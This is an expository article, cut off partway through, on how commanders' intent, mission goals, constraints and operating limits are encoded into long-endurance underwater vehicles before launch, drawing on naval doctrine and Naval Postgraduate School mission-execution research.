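# Encoding a commander's intent into long-endurance underwater vehicles before launch

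## What has to be decided before the vehicle dives

An unmanned underwater vehicle is a robot submarine, and the kind built for long missions has no cable to a ship. Scientists use these vehicles to map the seabed and sample the water, and navies use them for surveillance and mine detection. Some now stay underwater for weeks because of better batteries and better inertial navigation, which works out a vehicle's position from measurements of its own motion.

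For nearly all of that time nobody can steer them. Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle has to communicate by acoustic modem, which carries very little data. *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) puts the rate between vehicles at about 100 bytes a minute and the delay between a vehicle and its operators at 10 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a full day of unbroken transmission carries 144 kilobytes, about the size of one small photograph. Operators could therefore adjust a mission every hour at best, and perhaps only every day, so the software on board had to make any faster adjustments. Modems may have improved since 2010, but *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) still describes the links as slow, delayed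 and prone to interference, and also concludes that a submerged vehicle must plan and steer without an operator.

So the vehicle's instructions have to be loaded before launch. Navies faced a similar problem long before robots, whenever they sent a ship over the horizon. *Fleet Warfare* (2021), the U.S. Navy's doctrine for war between fleets, distinguishes three approaches to command. In command by direction, the commander watches the battle and personally orders each move. The underwater equivalent is remote control, which the acoustic link rules out. In command by planning, the commander tries to settle every move in advance. In command by influence, which the Navy also calls mission command, the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how.

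Early underwater vehicles ran on command by planning. Their owners loaded a list of waypoints (positions to pass through), each with a depth and perhaps a speed, and looked at the data after recovery. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to caution. A wary owner of a drone aircraft can keep hold of the remote control, but underwater vehicles have none, so their wary owners made missions as predictable as possible. The sea, however, is not predictable for weeks at a time. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that currents shift, obstacles turn up, and a route drawn from old charts often becomes unusable partway through. The vehicle then needs some knowledge of what the plan was for, much as a human subordinate has under mission command.

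### Commander's intent

The military calls that knowledge commander's intent. Navy doctrine defines it as a short, clear expression of "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". The end state is the situation the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. Intent is meant to let subordinates achieve that result without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Similarly, the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, in a passage reprinted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, says subordinates should be able to leave the original plan when something unforeseen happens and still act consistently with their commanders' aims. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* says the duty to state intent clearly grows with the likelihood of bad communications. By that standard, a submerged vehicle needs about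 as clear a statement of intent as any subordinate could.

*Operations* (U.S. Army, 2022) describes an example from the Battle of Midway. On 4 June 1942, dive bombers from the carrier *Enterprise* reached their designated coordinates, out of radio range of their ship, and found no enemy. Their leader, Lieutenant Commander Clarence McClusky, kept searching although fuel was running low. He sighted a Japanese destroyer and followed it to the Japanese carriers. His attack happened to coincide with that of a squadron from the *Yorktown*, and together they fatally damaged three carriers.

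The Army tells this as a story of disciplined initiative and mentions no written statement of intent, so it is weak evidence for the value of such statements. McClusky knew that the coordinates mattered only because the carriers might be there. A waypoint in a vehicle's memory doesn't include that reason, so a statement of intent would have to supply it. A sensible rule that sent the aircraft home at a fixed fuel level might also have turned McClusky back before he saw the destroyer. Initiative carried risks that morning too. Lieutenant Commander John Waldron, leading a torpedo squadron from the *Hornet*, decided his group's heading was wrong, broke formation and found the Japanese carriers, but the defenders shot down his entire squadron, which had no fighter cover.

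A second case, which the Navy studies at length in its doctrine, involves choosing between goals. In June 1944 Admiral Raymond Spruance commanded the fleet covering the American landing on Saipan. On 17 June he wrote an aggressive plan to destroy the approaching Japanese fleet, based on his unstated assumption that the Japanese meant to fight at close quarters off the island. Later reports suggested that they were keeping their distance and might slip around him to attack the transports. Within a day he had dropped the plan, and he then refused his carrier commander's proposal to steam west and attack. People argued about that decision at the time and still do. Spruance changed his plan but still ranked protecting the landing above sinking the enemy fleet. People can write a ranking like that into a machine's orders, though they can't do the same with an admiral's judgment.

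The rest of the practice probably does not carry over so easily, because human subordinates bring a great deal to an intent statement that is not on the page. The Navy builds mission command on trust, training and a shared understanding of the end state, which it cultivates through exercises, war games and daily contact. The Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent* bases the proper length of the statement on how long the commander has worked with these subordinates and how much experience they have between them. Software has no such history with anyone, which suggests that its version must be far longer and far more explicit. Short statements do not always work well even among people. Captain Bill Shafley complained in *Put the Commander back in Commander’s Intent* that naval intent statements are seldom understandable, let alone actionable, because staffs fill them with jargon.

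In *Commander's Intent 3.0* (2020), the U.S. Submarine Force counts unmanned undersea vehicles among its forces. The document's end state is a force that strengthens deterrence, combines its combat power with the other services and has skilled crews under capable leaders. A submarine captain, whom the document urges to use the full extent of a captain's authority, can act on that statement, but loading it into a vehicle would not change the vehicle's course. Even for its crews, the Submarine Force backs the statement with ten classified campaign plans that direct operations over the following 18 months.

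### An invented survey

A concrete mission makes the decisions easier to follow. The one below is invented, and no real vehicle or operation lies behind its numbers.

A navy wants a map of a patch of seabed 1,000 km from its base so that engineers can choose a route for a telecommunications cable. It sends one unarmed vehicle. With no accompanying ship or relay buoys, the vehicle can reach its operators only by surfacing and using radio. It travels at 1.5 m/s and spends 14 days on site. Its motors, sonar and computers together draw 1.5 kW, and its battery holds 1,500 kWh.

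At that speed the trip takes 7.7 days each way, which makes the whole mission a little over 29 days long. On site, the vehicle can cover about 1,800 km of survey lines. The battery can power all of this with roughly 440 kWh left over if nothing goes wrong. The commander's intent is to map the area well enough to choose a cable route across it, and to bring the vehicle and its data home.

Suppose that on the fifth day on site the sonar picks up fishing nets across a quarter of the area. A crew would decide what to do based on what the map is for. If the cable could run anywhere in the area, the crew would skip that quarter and survey the rest properly. If the cable had to pass through that quarter, the crew would wait or work around the edges, and give up some other part instead. A vehicle that holds only a list of waypoints has no basis for choosing between these options. Depending on how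 its owners set it up, it will swim into the nets, stop, or go home.

### The software between the orders and the propeller

The vehicle's behavior in that situation depends on which software holds the orders and where in that software they are. There are four layers to consider, though a vehicle may not have all of them.

Vehicle control, the lowest level, takes a heading, a speed and a depth, and moves the fins and propeller until the instrument readings match.

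The next layer up consists of behaviors, software modules that each handle one aspect of the vehicle's conduct. In the survey, one behavior might follow the current survey line, another keep the vehicle clear of the bottom, and a third avoid ships. Behaviors often call for different actions at the same moment, so the vehicle needs a rule, called arbitration, to resolve them into one action. In MOOS-IvP, the open-source software that Benjamin and colleagues developed, each active behavior scores the possible headings, speeds and depths, and a solver looks for the best combination, typically one to four times a second.

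An executive carries out a plan step by step. It starts the transit, checks that the vehicle has arrived, starts the first survey line, and reports whether each step worked. Not every system has a separate program for this. In MOOS-IvP, the user defines modes, each with its own active behaviors, and conditions, events or operator commands switch the vehicle between them. This mode switching does part of an executive's work.

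The top layer, on vehicles that have one, is an onboard planner, which works out the sequence of steps from goals while the vehicle is under way. Given the nets, an onboard planner could drop the blocked survey lines and reorder the rest. An executive alone could only report that a line had failed and take whatever alternative the people ashore had written for that event. Robotics also uses "planner" more narrowly for software that finds paths, such as the planners that Vishwakarma and colleagues review. Some of these plan a long route from a map, and others repeatedly replan the next short stretch from sonar and other sensor readings. Either kind can get the vehicle around a net, but neither can judge whether the survey line beyond it is still worth the time.

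Many designers divide these layers between two computers, an arrangement that Benjamin and colleagues call the backseat driver. The manufacturer's computer handles navigation and vehicle control, while a second computer, in the payload, runs the autonomy software. The first streams data on the vehicle's position and movement to the second, which sends back headings, speeds and depths to follow. The main benefit is that the same autonomy software can run on vehicles from different makers. Benjamin and colleagues ran theirs on several models of underwater vehicle and on surface craft.

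The split also matters to the person writing the orders, because all information about the mission's purpose stays in the back seat and the front seat receives only three numbers. If the payload computer sends a heading that leads into a forbidden area, the controller will follow it unless someone has also put limits into the controller.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots*, argue that perception, planning and control cannot be treated as separate modules under water. How the vehicle moves affects what its sensors can pick up, poor sensing leads to poor plans, and poor plans push the controller into maneuvers that waste energy and make the position estimate even worse. Their argument is conceptual, made in a review article, and they do not reject a layered design as such. But it suggests that an order meant for one behavior can affect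 the rest of the mission. In the cable survey, an instruction to slow down for a sharper sonar picture also cuts the number of lines the vehicle can finish in 14 days.

### What the people ashore have to settle

The first decision is what counts as a successful survey, in terms a program can test. "Well enough to choose a cable route" has to be turned into mission orders, the full set of goals, constraints and fallbacks loaded before launch. These orders specify how much of the area to cover, at what resolution, and which parts to survey first. Someone also has to set the limits that apply whatever the goals are, such as how deep the vehicle may go, which waters it must avoid, when it must start for home and how much battery it must keep in reserve.

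The staff may write a contingency branch for each failure they can foresee, giving the vehicle an alternative course of action when a stated condition occurs. For the worst failures they need abort conditions, which make the vehicle give up its task and take a default action such as surfacing, stopping, waiting or returning. None of these defaults is safe everywhere. Surfacing lets the vehicle contact its operators, for example, but in a shipping lane it may also lead to a collision with a ship.

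The staff must also decide how much weight each behavior gets when two conflict, since the vehicle will meet such conflicts many times an hour with no one to ask. They must also make a larger choice between loading a script, meaning a fixed sequence of actions with set parameters and time limits, and loading goals that an onboard planner turns into actions at sea. A script is easier to predict, but a planner may save the survey when the nets appear. The planner may also produce a sequence that nobody ashore has reviewed.

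Someone has to check the orders before launch, either by simulation or by model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a model for any that breaks a stated rule. The staff also have to ask which situations their orders do not cover, and whether they are willing to send the vehicle anyway.

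## Turning a commander's intent into mission orders

The staff must turn the cable survey commander's one sentence of intent into a file that a computer can run. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, have worked on this translation since the early 1990s, using both simulations and their own small robot submarines. In their approach, people ashore do all the interpreting, then give the vehicle a set of goals, the order in which to try them, and the conditions under which it must stop.

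### Three levels, modeled on a submarine's crew

The work started from problems with building robot software that Byrnes (1993) described in *The Rational Behavior Model*. Users gave their requirements to software analysts, who then had to consult hardware specialists, and he blamed this chain of translation for errors and misunderstandings. Missions were also hard to change later, because the code for any high-level ability was spread throughout the program.

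Byrnes split the software into three levels and proposed a different kind of programming for each. The Strategic level holds the mission as a set of rules, which a mission specialist can modify in the field without changing the levels below. The Tactical level contains the vehicle's behaviors. The Execution level runs the hardware in real time.

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) compare these levels to a submarine's crew. The Execution level does the work of the sailors at the diving planes and rudder. The Tactical level does the work of the watch officers, such as following waypoints, avoiding obstacles and tracking the vehicle's surroundings. The Strategic level takes the captain's place.

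The comparison overstates what the Strategic level can do. A captain can look at the chart and the battery gauge, but this software handles no positions, depths or times. It starts a goal, waits for a report from the Tactical level, and chooses the next goal from that report alone. In the terms used earlier, it is an executive rather than an onboard planner.

Byrnes drew missions as trees in which a goal branches into subgoals. The vehicle has to complete every subgoal in some groups and only one in others. The tree doesn't fix the order of events, so he had the program always work downward and from left to right. He also drew missions as state diagrams, with a priority number on each path in case the conditions for two paths held at once. His evidence was a simulation of the school's own vehicle.

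Later the school's Phoenix vehicle ran a Strategic level of this type at sea. Its program, written in the logic language Prolog, held rules and facts and searched for a way to satisfy the mission's goals. Phoenix completed its missions, but the group came to distrust the method because the vehicle's actions depended on deductions that nobody could list in advance, and a contradiction among the rules could make those actions unpredictable. McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2011), in *A Universal Multiphase Mission Execution Automaton (MEA) with Prolog Implementation*, also described struggling to write Strategic-level orders that a mission specialist who didn't program could read.

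### A vocabulary for orders

As part of the answer, Duane Davis developed a common language, the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), in his doctoral work at the school. It uses XML, a text format with labeled fields that both people and programs can read, and it has two vocabularies. The lower one contains helm orders, such as a course to steer or a depth to hold. The upper one contains twelve types of goal: attack, decontaminate, demolish, illuminate an area, jam, mark a target, monitor transmissions, patrol, rendezvous, reposition, sample the environment, and search.

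Each goal has parameters. One of the group's examples orders a search of a box 500 by 3,000 meters, within a range of depths, with a 0.8 probability of detecting the targets. The Tactical level works out the search pattern, so the order doesn't prescribe a track. Somebody has translated "search thoroughly" into the 0.8 probability, which a program can test.

The vocabulary also limits what a commander can ask for. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (2016), Davis, Brutzman and colleagues reported that their language and simulator fully supported both writing and testing for only three of the twelve goal types: patrol, reposition and search. None of the twelve fits the cable survey very well. The closest is search, defined as looking for lost or unlocated objects or persons. The staff would have to stretch that definition, or find someone to write and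 test a new goal type.

### A mission as a graph of goals

McGhee and colleagues replaced the Strategic level's deductions with a fixed table of steps. They started from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite list of states and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Their version, the Mission Execution Automaton, replaces the tape with anything that can carry out a command and answer a question, such as a robot with sensors or a person at a keyboard. Each state is a goal. The program issues the command for that goal, asks for the result, and looks up what to do next.

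In symbols, the table is a function δ(goal, outcome) = next goal, together with a starting goal and a set of final states. Their example mission has five goals:

1. Search Area A. If this succeeds, go to Goal 2, and otherwise to Goal 3.
2. Take a sample from Area A. If this succeeds, go to Goal 3, and otherwise to Goal 5.
3. Search Area B, then go to Goal 4 either way.
4. Meet a second vehicle in Area C, then go to Goal 5 either way.
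5. Return to base. If this succeeds, the mission is complete, and otherwise the vehicle aborts.

If the search of Area A fails, the vehicle searches Area B next, which is written δ(search Area A, failure) = search Area B. The table can be drawn as a graph, with goals as boxes and outcomes as arrows between them. The program that reads the table stays the same from one mission to the next, and the staff write only the table.

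In these first versions a goal could only succeed or fail. When Brutzman and colleagues added constraints in 2013, they counted a violation as a failure but proposed a third outcome as a possible improvement. By 2016 the design included it. A goal now ends in success, in failure if the vehicle can't achieve it, or in a constraint violation if the vehicle could continue only by breaking a limit. The group wants this last signal to come before the vehicle breaks the limit, so that it stops in time.

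Giving constraint violations their own arrow, separate from failures, is useful because the sensible next step may differ. A vehicle whose sonar has died may as well go home, but one that has reached the edge of a forbidden area can probably still search elsewhere.

A constraint can apply to the whole mission or to particular goals. Davis and colleagues give seven for the example mission. Three apply throughout: the vehicle must keep its navigation error "within acceptable limits", have working safety equipment, and be able to detect ships within 5,000 meters. All mission systems must work during the searches and the sampling but need not work afterward. For the first four goals, the vehicle must stay 1,000 meters from shipping lanes or at least 20 meters deep, and it must keep 1,000 meters from any ship it detects. On the way home, it must stay at least 20 meters deep.

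Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint to have a yes-or-no answer, whether it comes from a person, a simulator or the vehicle's own sensors. "Acceptable limits" doesn't meet that test until someone puts a number on it. The 20-meter rule for the trip home is precise enough. A crew would understand that it lapses when it's time to surface for pickup, but for the vehicle, the staff have to write surfacing as a separate step or an exception. Otherwise the vehicle could violate the constraint at the end of its last goal, when it surfaces at the recovery point.

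A constraint on the whole mission can also prevent the vehicle from returning to base. If the navigation error stays above its limit, the violation ends each goal in turn, including the return, and the vehicle moves through the graph to an abort. The staff would do better to set a tight limit for the goals that need accuracy and a looser one for the trip home.

In 2016 the group could write and test constraints on areas, depth zones, time windows and navigation accuracy, but it could do neither for the rules that prevent collisions between ships. Those would have needed a path planner that applied the rules and a model of what the vehicle's sensors could detect.

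The last piece is the Mission Execution Ontology, which checks whether a mission makes sense and suits the vehicle. An ontology formally defines the kinds of things in a domain and how they may relate, in this case missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a vehicle can perform a mission only if it can accomplish every goal and identify every constraint in it. Standard reasoning software written for web data can then check for violations. The group found some of the rules awkward to express in the web standard, including the ban on loops, which it left to a separate program.

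If the orders for the cable survey included a constraint on fishing nets, this check should reject a vehicle with no means of detecting nets. But the software relies on what people have declared, so if someone has recorded that the sonar detects nets, the check passes however badly the sonar performs in the survey area. That may be why the method includes simulation as well as logical tests. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a later report from the school for the defense company Raytheon, the staff express the orders in the ontology, test them for logical coherence, and refine them for simulation, repeating these steps until the orders are ready.

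### Three requirements

Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee, the main figures in the later work, set three requirements for mission orders. They are concerned that an operator can answer for a robot's conduct only if the operator could have foreseen it.

The first requirement, which they call semantic correctness, is that the operator must fully understand the mission definition and be able to confirm that it moves from each task to the next as intended in all foreseeable circumstances. The graph suits this well because a person can play the part of the vehicle at a keyboard and try every path before launch.

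Consistent clarity means that the vehicle runs the same description that the operator approved, with no step in between that could change its meaning. AVCL is attractive partly because software can convert it into the command languages of many different robots, but each conversion is such a step. Brutzman and colleagues describe testing orders in a form for people and then translating them into a form for robots. On a vehicle with a backseat driver, the last translation reduces the orders to a heading, a speed and a depth.

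Under executable composition, a mission may contain only behaviors that people already trust this vehicle to perform. The vehicle must also recognize when it can't carry out a task and keep checking its constraints. The ontology can confirm that each goal matches a declared ability, but trust has to come from trials. A behavior that worked well on day trips near the coast may perform worse in the third week of a long mission.

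### What the operator said and what the operator meant

The group argues that robots do exactly what people tell them to do, regardless of what those people meant or thought they had said. Its published examples give this claim some support.

Brutzman and colleagues print two plain-English rules for a test mission. Under one, a vehicle that can't search Area A ethically goes to Goal 4, the meeting with the second vehicle. In the log printed with the rules, the tester reports that the vehicle can't search Area A ethically, and the program orders Goal 3, a search of Area B. This may be only a slip in the numbering, but either the rule or the program is wrong. The log shows no error, so someone has to compare it with the rule to notice the mismatch.

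A wrong number is even harder to spot. In a draft of later work, the group describes a search between 25 and 50 meters deep, but the order printed beside it allows 75 meters. A format checker would accept either figure.

The example mission has a different problem. In one test log from McGhee and colleagues, the vehicle searches Area A, fails to get a sample, returns to base without searching Area B, and reports "Mission succeeded". The program followed its orders correctly, since a failed sample sends the vehicle home. But a failed search of Area A sends it on to Area B, and the orders don't include a reason for the difference. Perhaps the commander thought a failed sample meant broken equipment, or someone drew the arrow to the wrong box, but a reader can't tell from the graph.

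The claim holds for the graph, given the reports that reach it, but it goes too far at the Tactical level and so holds less well for the vehicle as a whole. An operator can correctly order a search with a 0.8 chance of detection, and the search can fall well short of that because the sonar worked worse than the software assumed. The vehicle can still report success and follow the matching arrow, even though it hasn't done what the operator ordered. The group concedes that nobody can test a Tactical search routine against every possible seabed, and its remedy is a time limit that turns any overrun into a failure. That limit doesn't catch a search that finishes on time but wrongly reports success.

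Because an order's words may not capture what the commander means, Davis and colleagues warn operators not to expect common sense from a robot. They also rule out letting it reason from general principles, because that would make its behavior unpredictable. This excludes much of what commander's intent is for, because a human subordinate who adapts a plan to its purpose is reasoning from a general principle, as McClusky was when he kept searching.

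The group has a serious reason for the exclusion. The stated aim of the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* is for commanders to be confident when they authorize life-saving or lethal force from robots, and few commanders would want an armed vehicle to improvise. Brutzman and colleagues give the example of a vehicle trailing an enemy submarine that escapes into a prohibited marine preserve. Their vehicle would abandon the mission or refer the decision to a commander. That is sensible when a commander is within reach, but a vehicle weeks from home would have to surface to refer the decision, and in this example it would lose the submarine.

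How well this works depends on whether the staff can foresee most of what will happen. Some freedom is less risky, and probably more useful, for an unarmed survey vehicle, since the worst outcome of a bad choice is usually a poor map or a lost vehicle.

### Goals with values attached

The British Ministry of Defence funded the Battlespace Access Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (BAUUV) program, which let the vehicle make some of its own decisions. *Autonomous AUV Mission Planning and Replanning*, by Woodrow, Purry and colleagues, describes work for the program. The team had concluded that detailed plans written in advance would not suit some long military missions, because the vehicle, the sea and the task could all change along the way.

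The user of their prototype draws goals on a digital chart, choosing from types such as launch, search, reconnaissance, communication, loiter and recovery. Each goal has a position, a duration and a utility value, a number for how much the goal is worth. The user can add an earliest and latest time and name other goals that constrain this one. Exit criteria end the goal on a detection, a timeout, a command or completion.

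Software on the vehicle, rather than the user, selects and orders the goals using rough estimates of the resources they need. It then makes detailed plans for the selected goals, and starts again if those plans need more resources than are available. In one simulated test with five goals, it kept four and dropped the fifth, which had a lower priority and needed more energy than the vehicle had left.

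Users can also set weights for energy, time, physical risk and risk of detection on the route between goals. The planner looks for the route with the lowest weighted total. Woodrow and colleagues call this mixture of weights the vehicle's "personality". Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing a shallow bank uses 20 kWh and carries 3 points of physical risk, while going around it uses 26 kWh and carries 1 point. If each point of risk counts as 1 kWh, crossing has the lower total, 23 against 27. If each point counts as 4 kWh, going around does, 30 against 32. The weight encodes how much energy the commander would use to avoid a given risk, a part of intent that users can't encode with an arrow between two goals.

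This freedom makes it harder for the user to know what the vehicle will do. The user's console has its own copy of the planner, so the user can check the goals before loading them. Woodrow and colleagues expect this copy and the vehicle's to diverge during the mission as the vehicle falls behind or replans. The user therefore approves the goals and their values, but the vehicle may follow a sequence that nobody reviewed. The evidence for the method is also thin. Woodrow and colleagues reported simulations, with trials on a vehicle planned for spring 2006, and said that operational rules and databases of constraints still had to be defined before users would have confidence in the method.

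### The cable survey in five goals

Suppose the engineers prefer a corridor across the survey area that takes up half of the 1,800 km of survey lines. The orders might look like this in the Naval Postgraduate School's form.

| Goal | Main constraints | After success | After failure | After a constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Travel to the area | Stay out of forbidden waters | Goal 2 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
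| 2. Map the preferred corridor | Keep clear of nets; keep position error small; keep enough battery to get home | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 3 |
| 3. Map the rest of the area | Same as Goal 2 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Surface and radio a summary | No ship nearby | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to base | Stay out of forbidden waters | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The third outcome, a constraint violation, matters most in Goal 2. A failure there probably means a broken sonar, so the vehicle reports and goes home, while a constraint violation sends it to the other half of the area. The whole graph allows 69 runs from start to finish, few enough for one person to step through.

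On the fifth day, after mapping about 600 km of the corridor's 900 km of lines, the vehicle reaches the nets, which cover the remaining 300 km and some of the ground beyond. Goal 2 ends in a constraint violation and Goal 3 begins. Goal 3 also ends when the vehicle reaches the same nets along that goal's lines. The vehicle surfaces, sends its summary and heads home, perhaps with several days of survey time unused. If it gets there, its log will show "mission complete", although the engineers have no complete route across the area.

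The staff could improve on this by writing the Tactical behavior to skip blocked lines and letting the goal succeed at, say, 90% coverage. They could also give each line its own goal. With lines 30 km long, that makes 60 goals and 180 arrows, which a person could still read through, but it allows far more possible runs than anyone could try. The vehicle could come back later, in case the fishermen have hauled in their nets. Because the graph can't contain loops, the staff would have to add the second attempt as a separate goal before launch.

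Even the improved orders leave out part of what the commander wanted:

| Part of the commander's intent | Place in the orders |
|---|---|
| Map the area | Goals 2 and 3 |
| Bring the vehicle and its data home | Goal 5, with some of the data sent early in Goal 4 |
| Map it "well enough" | A coverage figure inside Goals 2 and 3; no place for the worth of a partial map |
| Make it possible to choose a cable route | No place |
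| Save the data or the vehicle, if it can't be both | No place |

Leaving out the cable route does the most harm. With a threshold of 90%, a map that covers 89% of the corridor fails, just like one that covers 5%, though the engineers might be able to use the first if the gap lay at the edge. A map with a gap of only 5% would pass, but it could be useless if the gap ran right across the corridor.

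BAUUV's form would recover some of this. The staff could give the corridor a value of 60 and the rest of the area 30, with a time window wide enough for the vehicle to try the corridor again in the second week. But if the cable has to run through the corridor, a map of the rest is worth almost nothing without it, and the 30 points shouldn't count if the corridor goes unmapped. The staff might be able to express that by making one goal constrain the other, if they thought of it before launch.

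*Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) includes a catch-all for unforeseen events. Its mission sends an air or surface drone to help find a sailor who has fallen from a ship. Any unexpected problem leads to a final state in which the drone halts and waits for orders from the ship's crew, who are nearby. A survey vehicle that halted underwater 1,000 km from base could wait until its battery ran out, so the staff have to specify some other response.

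## Setting limits on area, depth, time and energy

The cable survey's orders still need numbers in place of phrases such as "keep enough battery to get home" and "keep position error small". The vehicle will check each limit against its own instruments, so the staff must allow for their possible error.

### The operating-region behavior

MOOS-IvP checks such limits with a behavior called BHV_OpRegion. *An Overview of MOOS-IvP and a Users Guide to the IvP Helm* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) lists four: a boundary on the chart, a maximum depth, a minimum altitude (height above the seabed) and a maximum running time. The behavior doesn't check any limit that the staff leave out.

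BHV_OpRegion monitors the vehicle's limits but does not steer. When the vehicle breaks a limit, the behavior triggers an all-stop and the autonomy software gives up control, a response the staff may want to replace with a better one. The behavior also publishes the distance and time left to the boundary, so that other behaviors can turn the vehicle before it gets there.

Benjamin's *The OpRegionV24 Behavior* describes a replacement that can also steer the vehicle. It uses three nested areas. The mission should take place in the core. If the vehicle leaves the "save" area around the core, the behavior favors headings that lead back in. If it leaves the outermost "halt" area, the behavior orders an all-stop. Only the area limit has this middle stage. A vehicle that goes too deep, gets too close to the seabed or runs for too long is stopped at once.

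On most commercial vehicles, the manufacturer's computer enforces limits on depth, altitude and time. Benjamin suggests setting tighter limits on the payload computer, so that the autonomy software can correct the vehicle before the manufacturer's computer stops it. Neither version of the behavior limits energy or sets a minimum depth, and the cable survey needs both.

### Area

The boundary in BHV_OpRegion has to be a convex polygon, a shape without dents or holes, so the staff can't draw the whole sea and cut out the forbidden parts. They have to choose a polygon that avoids every forbidden area, even if it also excludes water the vehicle could use. Other formats allow cutouts. In OpenJAUS, a software toolkit for unmanned vehicles, the message that sets an operating zone can include a list of keep-out areas, each with its own depth range.

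A polygon drawn tightly around the survey area would cause a worse problem. By default, the halt boundary takes effect only once the vehicle has been inside it, so that a vehicle can launch elsewhere and travel to its work. The survey vehicle would cross 1,000 km with no area limit. Two weeks later, it would get an all-stop when it crossed the boundary on its way home. The staff need a polygon that includes the route, or one that applies only during the survey.

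The vehicle also has to know where it is. It uses dead reckoning, which estimates position by adding up speed and heading over time from a known starting point. It usually measures speed with a Doppler velocity log, a sonar that bounces sound off the seabed and measures the shift in frequency. Small errors accumulate, so the position error grows until the vehicle gets a fix from outside, usually from GPS at the surface.

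If the survey vehicle drifts by 0.1% of the distance it has run and never gets a fix, it arrives with an error of 1.0 km. Fourteen days on site add 1,814 km of travel, which brings the error to 2.8 km. The vehicle could then be inside forbidden waters while its own estimate puts it 2.8 km outside them. The staff therefore have to keep the boundary at least 2.8 km from any forbidden area near the survey, and further if they want to allow for worse drift than assumed or for the vehicle's turning room.

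Benjamin's sample settings put the save boundary 5 meters outside the core and the halt boundary 15 meters outside it. That might suit a small boat with GPS, but the survey vehicle needs a buffer nearly 200 times as wide. The behavior also waits half a second before declaring that the vehicle has left the halt area, which filters out momentary false positions. The wait doesn't correct for drift, which shifts the position estimate gradually.

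Whether 0.1% is realistic depends on the vehicle. *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Range AUVs in Dynamic Under-Mapped Environments* (Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues) gives 0.1% to 2% as typical for survey vehicles on a straight run, and less than 0.05% for those with high-grade inertial navigation. *Improving Self-Consistency in Underwater Mapping Through Laser-Based Loop Closure (Extended)* (2023) gives 0.01% for the best systems. Vehicles built for endurance drift more. The Autosub Long Range family, which Britain's National Oceanography Centre built for missions of several months, drifts by about 1%. *A Deep Learning Approach To Dead-Reckoning Navigation For Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021) gives 3–4% for Tethys, a long-range vehicle from California, even with occasional GPS fixes.

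| Drift, as a share of distance run | Error on arrival (1,000 km) | Error after the survey (2,814 km) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 km | 0.3 km |
| 0.05% | 0.5 km | 1.4 km |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 1.0 km | 2.8 km |
| 1% | 10 km | 28 km |
| 3–4% | 30–40 km | 84–113 km |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because survey lines run back and forth, so a constant compass error on one line partly cancels on the next.

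Small vehicles drift more, largely because accurate navigation takes power. In *Terrain-Aided Navigation with Coarse Maps*, Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues consider adding an 18-watt gyrocompass, which finds north from the Earth's rotation, to the Autosub Long Range 1500. The gyrocompass would cut the vehicle's projected range from over 6,000 km to about 3,600 km. On the survey vehicle, the same instrument would use 13 kWh in 29 days, less than 1% of the battery. Assuming 0.1% drift is therefore fair for a large vehicle but optimistic for a small one.

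Even a large vehicle's position estimate drifts much faster when its velocity log can't reach the seabed. On the Autosub Long Range 6000, the log works reliably up to about 180 meters above the seabed. Any higher, the vehicle can measure its speed only through the water, which leaves out the current. Salavasidis and colleagues recalculated the tracks of three 2017 missions near Antarctica using speed taken from the propeller's revolutions. The error rose from 1.2 km to 41 km on a 194 km mission and from 0.3 km to 33 km on a 116 km mission, but reached only 2.9 km on the shortest, a 61 km mission. These were severe conditions, since currents there could exceed 0.6 m/s, almost the vehicle's own speed.

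The cable survey could run into a milder version of this problem. If 100 km of the trip out crosses water too deep for the log, with a current of 0.3 m/s, the vehicle spends 18.5 hours there and drifts up to 20 km, 20 times the error the staff allowed for on arrival. That drift would make the 2.8 km buffer useless, so the vehicle would need a position fix before it starts work.

Suppose forbidden waters run along one side of the area, parallel to the 30-km survey lines, which are 200 meters apart. A 2.8-km buffer would cover 14 of the 60 lines, nearly a quarter of the survey. Further position fixes during the survey would shrink the buffer. If the vehicle surfaces on arrival and every third day after that, it runs about 390 km between fixes, which adds 0.4 km of error.

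Diving back down adds more position error. If the seabed is 1,000 meters down and the vehicle descends at 0.5 m/s, the seabed is out of the log's range for about 27 minutes, and a 0.3 m/s current can carry the vehicle 0.5 km in that time. The buffer then has to be 0.9 km, which covers five lines but still gives back about two days of surveying. On the 194 km mission near Antarctica, most of the actual error also built up while the vehicle was descending and ascending.

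A vehicle can also get a fix without surfacing by matching the depths it measures against a chart. On the Antarctic data, this kept the position error to a few hundred meters, given a chart with a depth every 50 meters. That might help on the trip out, but not in the survey area, which the navy needs surveyed because it lacks good charts.

### Depth and altitude

A pressure sensor measures depth directly, and its error doesn't build up with distance traveled. Hull strength usually determines the maximum depth, so a vehicle built for 1,500 meters might get a limit of 1,400. A sonar pointed at the seabed, often the velocity log itself, measures altitude.

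The staff might also want to use a maximum depth to keep the vehicle off the bottom, and for that they would have to trust the chart. Salavasidis and colleagues estimate the error in a charted depth *h*, in meters, with a formula based on the international standard for soundings:

σ(h) = 0.5 × √(1 + (0.023h)²)

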